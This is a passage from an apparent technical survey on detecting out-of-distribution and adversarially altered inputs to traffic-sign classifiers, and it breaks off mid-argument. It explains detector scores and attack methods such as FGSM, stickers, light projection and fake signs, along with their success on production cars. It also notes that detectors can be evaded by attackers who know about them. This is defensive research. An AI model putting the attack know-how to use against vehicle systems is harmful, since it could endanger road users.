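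The last layer makes this worse. It computes weighted sums of the feature vector and adds small fixed offsets, so multiplying the feature vector by five multiplies the logits by about five. In the earlier speed-limit example, logits of 6.0, 5.2 and 1.0 gave a confidence of 69%. If an unfamiliar image produced a feature vector in the same direction but five times as long, the logits would be about 30, 26 and 5, and the confidence would rise to 98% even though the logits were in the same proportions.

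Most detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute an additional score, rather than adding a 44th class for everything else. Liang and colleagues argue against the extra class because the possible unfamiliar images are endless, so no training set can cover them. They add that a network might have to be very large to both classify signs and recognize unfamiliar images well.

### Energy and ODIN

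Confidence ignores the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

E(x) = −T × ln[exp(o₁/T) + exp(o₂/T) + … + exp(o₄₃/T)]

The o values are the logits, and T is a temperature, as in temperature scaling, normally left at 1. Higher energy suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Classes not shown in the table below have logits too low to affect the energy noticeably.

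| | Logit for "30" | Logit for "80" | Logit for "50" | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 69% | −6.4 |
| Second image | 1.0 | 0.2 | −4.0 | 69% | −1.4 |

For the first image, the exponentials are 403.4, 181.3 and 2.7, which add up to 587.4. The natural logarithm of that sum is 6.4, so the energy is −6.4. For the second image, the exponentials add up to 3.96, whose logarithm is 1.4, so the energy is −1.4. The two images have identical probabilities because each logit is exactly 5 lower for the second image, but the second image matches all the known classes much less strongly. A monitor that rejects any energy above −3 would accept the first image and reject the second.

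The two scores have a simple relationship. With T = 1,

ln(confidence) = o_max + E(x)

where o_max is the highest logit. Familiar images tend to have a high o_max and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel out and the confidence loses information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

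The energy score relies on familiar images producing larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training encourages this by raising the logit of the correct class. But training doesn't guarantee it, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss. The score also fails for the long feature vector in the earlier example, whose logits of 30, 26 and 5 give an energy of −30, making it look even more familiar than the first image in the table.

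Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unfamiliar general images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images using confidence and 33% using energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% with energy. Energy is not always the better score, since the AUROC on close-up pictures of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

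The gap can also be widened by further training on a large collection of unrelated images. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first term penalises familiar images with energy above a limit m_in, and the second penalises unrelated images with energy below a limit m_out. These terms reduced the share of wrongly accepted images to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for an older method, outlier exposure, in the same test. Outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes equal probabilities for unrelated images (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021).

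ODIN, the detector from Liang and colleagues, still uses the highest softmax probability but changes two things before computing it. The first is the temperature, which they often set to 1,000. The probabilities then become almost equal, but their order from image to image changes. For a large T and N classes, the highest probability is approximately

S(x; T) ≈ (1/N) × [1 + (o_max − o_mean)/T]

where o_mean is the average of all the logits. The score now measures how far the top logit stands above the average of all classes, whereas ordinary confidence depends mostly on the gap to the runner-up.

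The second change is a small adjustment to the image. ODIN calculates how each pixel value affects S and moves every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ln S(x; T))

The network then processes the adjusted image x̃, and the monitor rejects the prediction if S(x̃; T) is below a threshold. This works if the adjustment raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which Liang and colleagues observed in their tests. Without the adjustment, ODIN couldn't separate the two images in the energy table, because the differences between their logits are the same. Both would score 0.33398 at a temperature of 1,000 if the classifier had only those three classes.

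With one CIFAR-10 network, ODIN reduced the share of wrongly accepted images from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped images from another dataset. With a second network design, the share fell only from 38.9% to 23.4% on the same test. ODIN also takes longer than checking confidence, because it needs two forward passes through the network and one backward pass to calculate how each pixel affects the output.

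Choosing ε is a more basic difficulty. Liang and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but a car's designers can't collect examples of everything the car might meet. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticises the need for a separate value for each unfamiliar dataset and instead searches for ε using only familiar images.

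### Distances between feature vectors

Two other detectors compare an image's feature vector with those of the training images. The first uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much a class normally varies in each direction. For a feature vector z and a class c with mean μ_c, the squared distance is

d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose a feature vector has only two numbers, and a class has a mean of (2, 3), a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The vectors (4, 3) and (2, 5) are both 2 units from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 = 1 for the first and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second, because the class rarely varies that much in the second number.

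Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It calculates one mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes. For a new image, it finds the closest class and adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce the distance to that class, much as ODIN adjusts them to raise confidence. It then measures the distance to the closest class again. The detector repeats this for several layers and combines the distances in a weighted sum.

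A shared covariance matrix suits GTSRB because the smallest classes have only about 200 training images. For feature vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from one small class. Sharing the matrix assumes that all classes vary in the same way.

The method also assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional form of the bell curve. If that is true, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution and can be converted into the share of class members that lie at least as far away. In the two-number example, a squared distance of 1 corresponds to 61% and a squared distance of 16 to 0.03%. Nitsch and colleagues use this interpretation of the distance in their detector for road users.

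Abdelzad and colleagues point out that real feature vectors may not form Gaussian clouds. They also object that Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from examples of each unfamiliar dataset, which favours the detector in tests on the same dataset. Abdelzad and colleagues used a single layer in their own comparison. For a CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis detector rejected all images of random noise but wrongly accepted 68% of shrunken photographs from another collection, while a detector based on plain confidence accepted 36%.

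A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vector of every training image, often scaled to the same length, and measures the distance from a new vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. A large distance means that few training images resemble the new one. The method does not assume that the distribution of feature vectors has any particular shape.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors can disagree when one class has two separate clusters, such as daytime and dusk photographs of the same sign type. Suppose one feature is always near 1 by day and near 9 at dusk. The class mean is 5, so the Mahalanobis detector would treat a new image with a value of 5 as perfectly typical. The nearest-neighbour detector would measure a distance of about 4 and could flag the image.

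This flexibility requires more storage and computation. For the 39,209 training images in GTSRB and 128 features, the detector must store about 5 million numbers and search them for each new sign, while the Mahalanobis detector needs about 22,000 numbers for one layer. The choice of k also matters. GTSRB contains 30 images of each physical sign, so with k = 10, all ten neighbours could show the same physical sign. A larger k is a better test of whether the new image resembles the class in general.

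Both detectors rely on unfamiliar images producing unfamiliar feature vectors. A "40" sign may not produce one, because training favors features that separate the known speed limits and lets the network discard the rest. If the remaining features match those of "30" or "60", measuring the distance between feature vectors will not reveal the new sign.

### Recorded activation patterns and ranges

An activation monitor checks whether a new image activates the network's units in a way that the training images did not. In many layers, a unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so engineers can reduce its state to off (0) or on (1). For each class, the monitor stores the on-off patterns produced by the training images that the network classified correctly.

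For a layer with four units, a monitor might store two patterns for "30", 1101 and 1001. If a new image produces the pattern 0111 and the classifier predicts "30", the monitor compares 0111 with both stored patterns. It differs from 1101 in two places and from 1001 in three, so a monitor that tolerates only one difference would reject the prediction. A higher tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

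A range monitor instead stores the lowest and highest value of each unit for each class. If a unit stayed between 2.1 and 4.0 on all training images of "30", a value of 5.3 raises an alarm. This detects the feature vector that was five times too long if some of its values leave their normal range. A pattern monitor would miss it, because multiplying every value by five doesn't switch any unit on or off.

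Range monitors can miss unusual combinations of values. If two units were always both high or both low in training, an image that makes one high and the other low is unusual, but a range monitor won't flag it because each value is within its range. Pattern monitors can detect such a combination if it changes which units are on.

Both designs assume that the training images produced nearly all the normal behaviour. This is a strong assumption for a class with six or seven physical signs in the training set, because a new sign of that class could easily produce a slightly higher value or a new pattern and raise a false alarm.

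The choice of layer also affects what a monitor can detect. Abdelzad and colleagues argue against using late layers, because training shapes them to separate the known classes from each other, not from everything else. Their monitor averages the values in each map of an earlier layer, which gives a short list of numbers for each image. It then learns a boundary that encloses almost all the training images. The monitor flags any image outside the boundary as suspicious, whichever class the network predicts.

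In the CIFAR-10 test where the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 68% of unfamiliar photographs, this monitor accepted 8% and ODIN accepted 20%. Abdelzad and colleagues used one unfamiliar dataset to choose the layer, and three others led to the same choice. However, the best layer depended on both the network and its training data, so a sign classifier would need its own search. Their tests covered only digits and general photographs. A layer that responds to basic colours and textures may separate street signs from bedrooms well but fail to separate a "40" sign from a "30" sign.

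### Checking the sign's colour and shape

Traffic signs follow rules that general photographs don't. A stop sign is red and octagonal, so a prediction of "stop" for a blue circle must be wrong. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, tested such rules on GTSRB. They wrote one for each of the 43 classes, such as

class = stop → colour = red and shape = octagon

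They trained three separate networks on 35,000 of the training images to predict the class, main colour and shape of each sign. This needed no extra labelling, because a sign's class determines its colour and shape.

A Markov logic network, which is a set of logical rules with weights, combines the three answers. The suspicion score is

D(x) = −(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₄₃φ₄₃)

where φᵢ is 1 if the image satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight that the rule received in training. Breaking the stop-sign rule raises the score by its weight, about 4.89. An engineer can therefore trace an alarm to a specific rule, which is impossible with a single energy value or distance.

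Kirchheim and Ortmeier also combine the rules with another detector. They multiply D(x) by the share of familiar images that the other detector scores at least as high as x. A normal image keeps a strongly negative score, while an unusual one gets a score near zero, which is the suspicious end of the scale.

The OOD test images came from eight sources, including photographs of rooms, landscapes, plants and animals, and two kinds of random noise. The table shows average AUROCs over repeated training runs. For the last column, the team trained another network to separate traffic signs from a large collection of unrelated small images.

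| Detector | Alone | With rules | With rules and training on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 86.16% | – | – |
| Confidence | 98.96% | 99.60% | 99.90% |
| Energy | 99.05% | 99.50% | 99.77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.23% | 99.71% | 99.93% |
| Ensemble of networks | 99.80% | 99.89% | 99.95% |

Confidence alone already detected these images almost perfectly, and energy did barely better. Adding the rules to the ensemble raised the AUROC by only 0.09 percentage points, but it lowered the false positive rate at 95% detection from 0.86% to 0.54%. An earlier version of the method, which treated every broken rule as decisive, reached an AUROC of 99.85% with the ensemble.

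The rules alone were much weaker because they give most images the same score. Each rule applies only when the classifier predicts its class, so an image can break at most one, and many break none. If familiar signs almost never break a rule, an AUROC of 86% means roughly 72% of the unfamiliar images broke one and 28% passed. The rules can't rank the images that passed, and catching 95% of the unfamiliar images would have required rejecting 94% of the familiar ones.

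The rules can flag a photograph of a cat as out-of-distribution because each of the three networks must output a label it was trained on, and the three labels are unlikely to fit together. The class network might output "stop", the colour network "blue" and the shape network "triangle". This depends on the networks making different mistakes. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier had the networks share all but their last layers, the AUROC of the rules alone fell to 54%, close to chance.

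Like the colour and shape checks of Agarwal and colleagues, the rule is weakest on signs that look alike. If the classifier reads an unfamiliar "40" sign as "30", the prediction still satisfies the rule. The same happens if it mistakes any new danger sign with a red-bordered triangle for another danger sign. The combined system then depends entirely on the other detector. None of the eight test sources consists of traffic signs, so the high figures in the table are for far OOD inputs and provide little evidence about signs like these.

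### Adding signs by description

Vision-language models match images to written descriptions, so an engineer could add a new class, such as "speed limit 40", to the list of descriptions without collecting photographs and training a new classifier. The model would still have to choose from the list, so it would need an additional way to reject a sign that nobody had described.

Mishra and colleagues included a model of this type, LENS-Net, in their comparison of sign recognition systems. On the dense-traffic video, it correctly labelled 68.59% of signs, compared with 75.33% for Edge-TSR. It was also too demanding for the graphics processor of the small in-car computer, and it ran at only 0.44 frames per second on the main processor. They report no result for LENS-Net on the video of unfamiliar signs, so the comparison doesn't show whether its use of language helps with signs outside the training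 set.

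## Adversarial inputs altered to mislead the classifier

An attacker can alter a sign, or an image of it, so that a classifier misreads it but a person can still read it. In digital tests on GTSRB, the strongest attacks reduce accuracy from over 95% to under 10%. Altered signs have misled production cars far less reliably. Several detectors recognise known attacks well, but an attacker who knows about the detector can often evade it.

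### What counts as an adversarial input

The definition limits the size of the change and requires a wrong prediction. If x is an image that the classifier correctly reads as class y, an altered image x′ is adversarial when

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and the prediction for x′ is not y

Here d measures the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person still sees the same sign. If the classifier already misread x, the attacker didn't cause the error.

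Researchers measure the change to an image in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. If values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 allows every value to change by up to about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it can allow a large change to a few pixels. For stickers, researchers usually limit the sticker's area and allow any colours inside it.

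These limits only approximate what a person would notice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives an example from handwritten digits where the limit was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that answered "8" would be right.

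An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose, such as 80 km/h for a 30 km/h sign. Untargeted attacks are easier because any of GTSRB's 42 other classes is enough.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, shows why small changes can have a large effect:

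x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L is the classifier's loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The ODIN detector takes the same kind of step, but to raise the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier gives a 30 sign a logit of 7 for "30" and 2 for "80", a gap of 5, and the other classes are too low to matter. Its confidence in "30" is 99.3%. The image has 3,072 colour values, and suppose that changing any one of them by 1 would change the gap by 0.1. Moving one value by 0.03 then changes the gap by only 0.003. But if all 3,072 values move by 0.03 in the direction that narrows the gap, the total change is

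3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 9.2

The gap goes from 5 to −4.2, and the classifier now answers "80" with a confidence of 98.5%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half of the changes widen the gap and half narrow it. The total change in the gap is typically 0.1 × 0.03 × √3,072, or about 0.17. A classifier can therefore classify noisy camera images correctly and still fail on images altered by a deliberate pattern no stronger than the noise.

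Unlike this example, real networks are nonlinear, but their layers consist mostly of weighted sums, so their logits respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. Stronger attacks account for the remaining nonlinearity by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

### Digital and physical changes

A digital attack alters the image data after the camera has recorded it, while a physical attack alters what the camera records. In the stop sign example in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), the physical attacker can put a patch on the sign or interfere with the camera's imaging. A digital attacker can control every pixel but needs access to the data inside the car. A physical attacker doesn't need that access, but the altered sign has to mislead the classifier from different distances and angles and in different light.

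Some physical attacks leave no mark on the sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several attacks that use light. In one experiment, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. Others used shadows, or LEDs whose flicker is invisible to people but produces stripes in the camera image. Another team made reflective patches that affect the classifier only when headlights shine on them at night, so a daytime inspection could easily miss them.

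### Tests on production cars

Researchers disagreed early on about whether adversarial signs would work outside the laboratory, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes. One team altered road signs with posters and stickers and fooled classifiers in many of its drive-by tests, though it tested research classifiers rather than a car's own system. Another team argued that changes calculated for a digital image carry over poorly to the physical world. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently misled one car under real driving conditions.

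Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, made by best-selling brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the system. They designed the stickers using public research models, without access to the cars' software, as an outside attacker would. They then drove past each sign three times at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park and checked whether the car displayed the sign.

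Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. In the other two, the attack hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but no attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the same attacks were used on research models they were not designed for. Poor copying probably does not explain the difference, because the recreated attacks had success rates of 60.5% to 98.7% on the models they were designed for.

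Three runs are too few to rule out that an attack works on a particular car, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs 6% of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that the attacks don't transfer reliably. The tests also cover the whole recognition system, including the step that finds the sign, so they don't measure how often the classifier alone would misread an altered crop.

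Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign that had been in view for only one second, and still displayed it when they drove past its position a minute after the team had hidden it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

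Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. An attack that fakes a sign 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%.

Memory can't fully explain the vehicle results, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The stickers may have failed mainly because the cars' networks differ from the research models.

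Attacks that use fake signs have been more successful. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that look like ordinary roadside pictures to people but that recognition systems read as traffic signs. Commercial systems in cars from two leading brands read them as signs in 97% of runs. This fits the argument about memory, but the attack doesn't alter a real sign, so it provides little evidence about whether a car would misread a real sign that had been altered.

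Gupta and Passerone judge the sensor input to be the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system, because an attacker needs only a patch, a printed sign or a light source. They are judging how easy an attack is to attempt, and results from Wang and colleagues show that an easy attack can still fail on most cars. Gupta and Passerone also point out that studies use different datasets, models, attackers and measures, so their success rates are hard to compare.

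### The trace an attack leaves

An attack can change the classifier's confidence, the feature vector and the fine detail of the image. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, provides evidence on all three. Gasimov attacked six networks on each of four sign datasets: GTSRB, LISA (American), DFG (Slovenian) and Synset (computer-generated).

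The thesis used three digital attacks, each of which could change any colour value by up to 0.1. FGSM takes one step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several (ten in the thesis), and APGD, a stronger version of PGD, adjusts its step size as it goes. A ResNet18 network classified 99.18% of clean GTSRB images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 44.97% under FGSM, 28.63% under PGD and 3.41% under APGD.

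The effect on confidence depends on the attack. FGSM usually lowered it, and a detector using confidence alone had AUROCs between 65% and 99%. PGD and APGD often raised it. In 19 of the 48 combinations of network and dataset tested with these two attacks, the AUROC was below 50%, so attacked images tended to have higher confidence than clean ones. The lowest AUROC was 19%, for a ResNet18 on Synset under PGD, which means that an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in about 81% of pairs.

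An attack moves the feature vector towards those of the wrong class. To raise the logit for "80", it has to change the features that support "80", but it doesn't have to make the rest of the feature vector look like that of a real 80 sign. This may explain why detectors based on distances between feature vectors still worked in Gasimov's tests, where the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors had AUROCs between 75% and 99.5%. If the attacked feature vectors had looked exactly like those of real signs in the target class, these detectors would have done little better than guessing.

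An attack adds small irregularities to the image. Neighbouring pixels on a sign usually have similar colours because they belong to the same surface. An attack changes each pixel according to how the change affects the loss, so it may make one pixel slightly lighter and the next slightly darker. A model of normal sign images can measure these irregularities even if a person does not notice them.

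### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

Blurring an image slightly tends to cancel an adversarial pattern, because it averages neighbouring pixels whose values the attack shifted in opposite directions. The digits on the sign usually remain legible, so blurring changes the classifier's output more for an altered image than for a clean one. Feature squeezing uses this difference to detect altered images.

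Schotschneider and colleagues describe a detector by Kantaros and colleagues (2021) that measures the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + p₄₃ ln(p₄₃/q₄₃)

The p values are the class probabilities before the transformation, and the q values are the probabilities after it. Suppose a clean 30 sign gets 98% for "30" and 2% for "80", and blurring changes these to 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.012. An adversarial version gets 2% for "30" and 98% for "80", and blurring changes these to 70% and 30%. Its divergence is 1.09, about 90 times as large.

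Kantaros and colleagues tested their detector on networks that classify American and German signs, against digital and physical attacks. Physical attacks should be harder to detect by transforming the image, because a sticker that fools the network from several distances and angles already works under some blurring. A mild transformation may therefore not change the wrong prediction. The detector can also raise false alarms on small or faded signs, where a little blurring removes the detail that distinguishes a 30 from an 80.

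### Distance to the decision boundary

Another method measures an image's robustness radius, which is how much the image would have to change before the prediction changed. Many attacks stop soon after they cross a decision boundary, so their images should have a small radius. Schotschneider and colleagues report that a 2023 detector by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind the energy score) measured much smaller radii for adversarial images than for correctly classified ones. The tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, not traffic signs.

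In the linear example above, the radius is the gap between the two logits divided by 307.2, the total effect of changing all 3,072 values by 1. The clean image has a gap of 5 and a radius of 0.016. If an attack stops as soon as "80" leads by 0.5, the radius is 0.0016, and the monitor can easily tell the attacked image from the clean one. But the full attack gives "80" a lead of 4.2 and the image a radius of 0.014, almost the same as the clean image's. An attacker can therefore avoid this monitor by going well past the boundary, which also raises the confidence.

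Rejecting every image with a small radius would also cause false alarms on genuine but ambiguous signs. For example, a blurred "30" that the classifier only just gets right lies close to the boundary with "80", so its radius is small.

### Detecting attacks by input density

A density detector flags images that are unlikely under the training distribution. Gasimov used a normalizing flow, a network that transforms an image step by step into a list of numbers of the same length. Every step is reversible. Training on clean images adjusts the steps until the resulting numbers follow a bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate. The log-density of an image x is then

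ln p(x) = ln p_z(g(x)) + ln |det(∂g/∂x)|

where g is the whole transformation and p_z is the density of the bell curve. The last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x.

In a simplified example, an image has only one value, its brightness. If clean images have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the flow can use g(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.1, which maps 0.5 to 0 and 0.8 to 3. The correction is ln 10 in both cases, and the log-densities are 1.4 and −3.1, so the monitor would treat the second image as more suspicious. A real flow transforms thousands of values jointly and can learn that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

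Gasimov compared a version that used only the pixels with one that also used feature maps from the classifier's first layer. The feature maps were added because an attack might disturb the classifier's internal values more than the image. The table shows AUROCs against APGD, averaged here over the six networks. The last column gives the number of cases, across all three attacks, in which adding the feature maps improved the result.

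| Dataset | Pixels only | Pixels and features | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence | Features helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.3% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 63.6% | 0 of 18 |
| LISA | 95.1% | 95.5% | 93.1% | 57.1% | 15 of 18 |
| DFG | 85.1% | 91.5% | 84.8% | 49.9% | 15 of 18 |
| Synset | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 49.6% | 9 of 18 |

Both flows detected the attacks much better than confidence did, and much better than an autoencoder-based monitor, which never exceeded an AUROC of 70%. On GTSRB, the pixel-only flow separated clean images from FGSM and PGD attacks almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 99.96%.

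### Did the classifier's features hurt detection?

Gasimov concludes that adding features makes detection worse and attributes this to a "semantic alignment paradox". On this account, a successful attack makes the features resemble those of a real sign from the wrong class. The flow has learned that such features are normal, so it gives the attacked image a higher likelihood, and the features hide the irregularities in the pixels.

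The thesis's results don't support that general conclusion. Adding features improved detection in 39 of 72 cases, including most of those on LISA and DFG, but made it worse in every GTSRB case. For a ResNet18 on DFG, it raised the AUROC against APGD, the strongest attack, from 80.05% to 97.86%. If attacked features hid the irregularities, the AUROC should have fallen.

The explanation also fits poorly with the main comparison, for which Gasimov used the first layer. That layer responds to edges, colours and textures and has not yet combined them into anything like "80". Gasimov says that adversarial noise visibly disrupts these early features, so the features can't also imitate the wrong class well enough to hide the disruption.

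The number of added values may be a better explanation. An image has three colour channels, and the first-layer features added 24 to 100 more, depending on the network. With more values to model and the same number of training images, a flow learns the density less accurately. On LISA and DFG, adding features hurt only the network with 100 extra channels. Gasimov also mentions this difficulty as a second cause.

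Detection also got worse when Gasimov took features from deeper layers. That would fit the semantic explanation, since deeper features are closer to the final class. But deeper layers usually also have more channels, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. A fairer test would reduce the features from every layer to the same number of values before adding them.

The pixel-only flow has a clearer advantage in speed. On LISA, it added 0.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 to 22 milliseconds for the version that uses features. For GTSRB, where the pixel-only flow was also more accurate, it is clearly the better choice. For DFG, engineers would have to weigh the extra time the version with features takes against its large gain in detection.

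These results apply only to digital attacks that spread changes across the whole image. Gasimov notes that a sticker, which leaves most pixels untouched, might not make the image unusual enough for the pixel-only flow to detect. The limit of 0.1 also allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, roughly three times the 8 steps common in research on general images, and larger changes should be easier to detect. The thesis gives no false alarm rates for a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how often the monitor would reject clean signs.

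Most importantly, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker who also had access to the flow could look for a change that misleads the classifier while keeping the image's likelihood high. Gasimov describes this possibility but does not test it.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Detecting an altered image is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the monitor can reject the image without identifying the sign.

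A system is "robust" here if it reads the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly reads every altered version within the limit. Suppose a system is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and an attacker alters a clean 30 sign by up to 4 steps. If the system accepts the altered image, its answer must be "30". If it rejects the image, the new classifier searches all images within 4 steps of the altered image for one that the system accepts, and gives the system's answer for that one.

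The search always finds an image, because the clean sign is within 4 steps and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean sign. The system is robust over that distance, so it must classify any image it accepts there as "30". The new classifier is therefore right in either case. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

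The search would take far too long to be practical, but the new classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the known limits on robust classification seem to come from a lack of data rather than of computing power. A very strong result for a detector therefore implies a surprisingly strong classifier, and researchers should be equally sceptical of both.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors for handwritten digits and general photographs. The results of twelve implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones at the time. For example, the CIFAR-10 results of the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy under changes of up to 10 steps, while the best existing classifier reached 59%. Feature squeezing also failed the test.

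The main reason is that most of these studies had tested only fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector. Many detectors have failed against attacks designed to evade them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial inputs are much harder to detect than researchers had believed.

The proof doesn't show that any particular detector is wrong, and Tramèr leaves open the possibility that a slow search could make classifiers more robust. But the predicted relationship holds for defences with a mathematical guarantee. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 steps, and a separately developed detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

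The same reasoning applies to Gasimov's flow. Its near-perfect separation on GTSRB is best read as a result for three known attacks. If it held for every possible attack within the limit of 0.1, it would imply that there is a sign classifier that almost no change of up to 0.05 could mislead, and Gasimov does not claim this.

Tramèr's proof doesn't extend to stickers because it requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the area it covers as a single patch, and two small patches at opposite corners of a sign don't combine into one patch of twice the size. It is therefore still unknown whether stickers are easier to detect than to classify correctly.

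## Cases that fit two of the types or none

The labels "in-distribution error", "OOD input" and "adversarial input" depend on whether the prediction is wrong, where the image came from, and whether someone altered it on purpose, so one image can fit two of the labels and some images fit none. Some researchers argue that a monitor should be judged only on whether it catches wrong predictions. Flagging unfamiliar inputs can still be useful, because a correct prediction on one may be luck and monitors designed to catch errors can fail on badly damaged images.

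### Source, intent and correctness

Leaving intent aside, an input is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the prediction is either right or wrong.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A sharp German "30" sign read as "30" | A blurred German "80" sign read as "30" |
| Unfamiliar input | A snow-covered stop sign read as "stop" | A German "40" sign read as "30" |

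The bottom row contains the OOD inputs. The right-hand column contains the out-of-model-scope inputs, which are all the inputs the classifier misclassifies, whatever their source. An input from a novel class is always in the bottom right cell because none of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

An adversarial input also belongs in the right-hand column, because it counts as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers disagree about which row it belongs in. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks as a kind of OOD data, alongside novel classes and covariate shift. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin also co-wrote, describes them as a source of in-distribution errors. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution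 Covariate Shift?* (2024) calls them an artificial covariate shift, usually aimed at one model.

An adversarial image that differs from a familiar photograph by a few brightness steps is much closer to the training data than a photograph of a cat is. Taken literally, however, the definition of an OOD input covers the adversarial image too, because no camera took it. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) avoids this problem by treating familiarity and adversarial alteration as independent properties, so that both familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be either clean or adversarial.

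### The argument for judging monitors on wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it reads correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true class of x. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. It must be specific to the classifier, since two networks trained on the same photographs will misclassify different signs. A perfect OOD monitor would be the same for both networks, because it depends only on the training distribution.

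Their argument can be set out as six premises:

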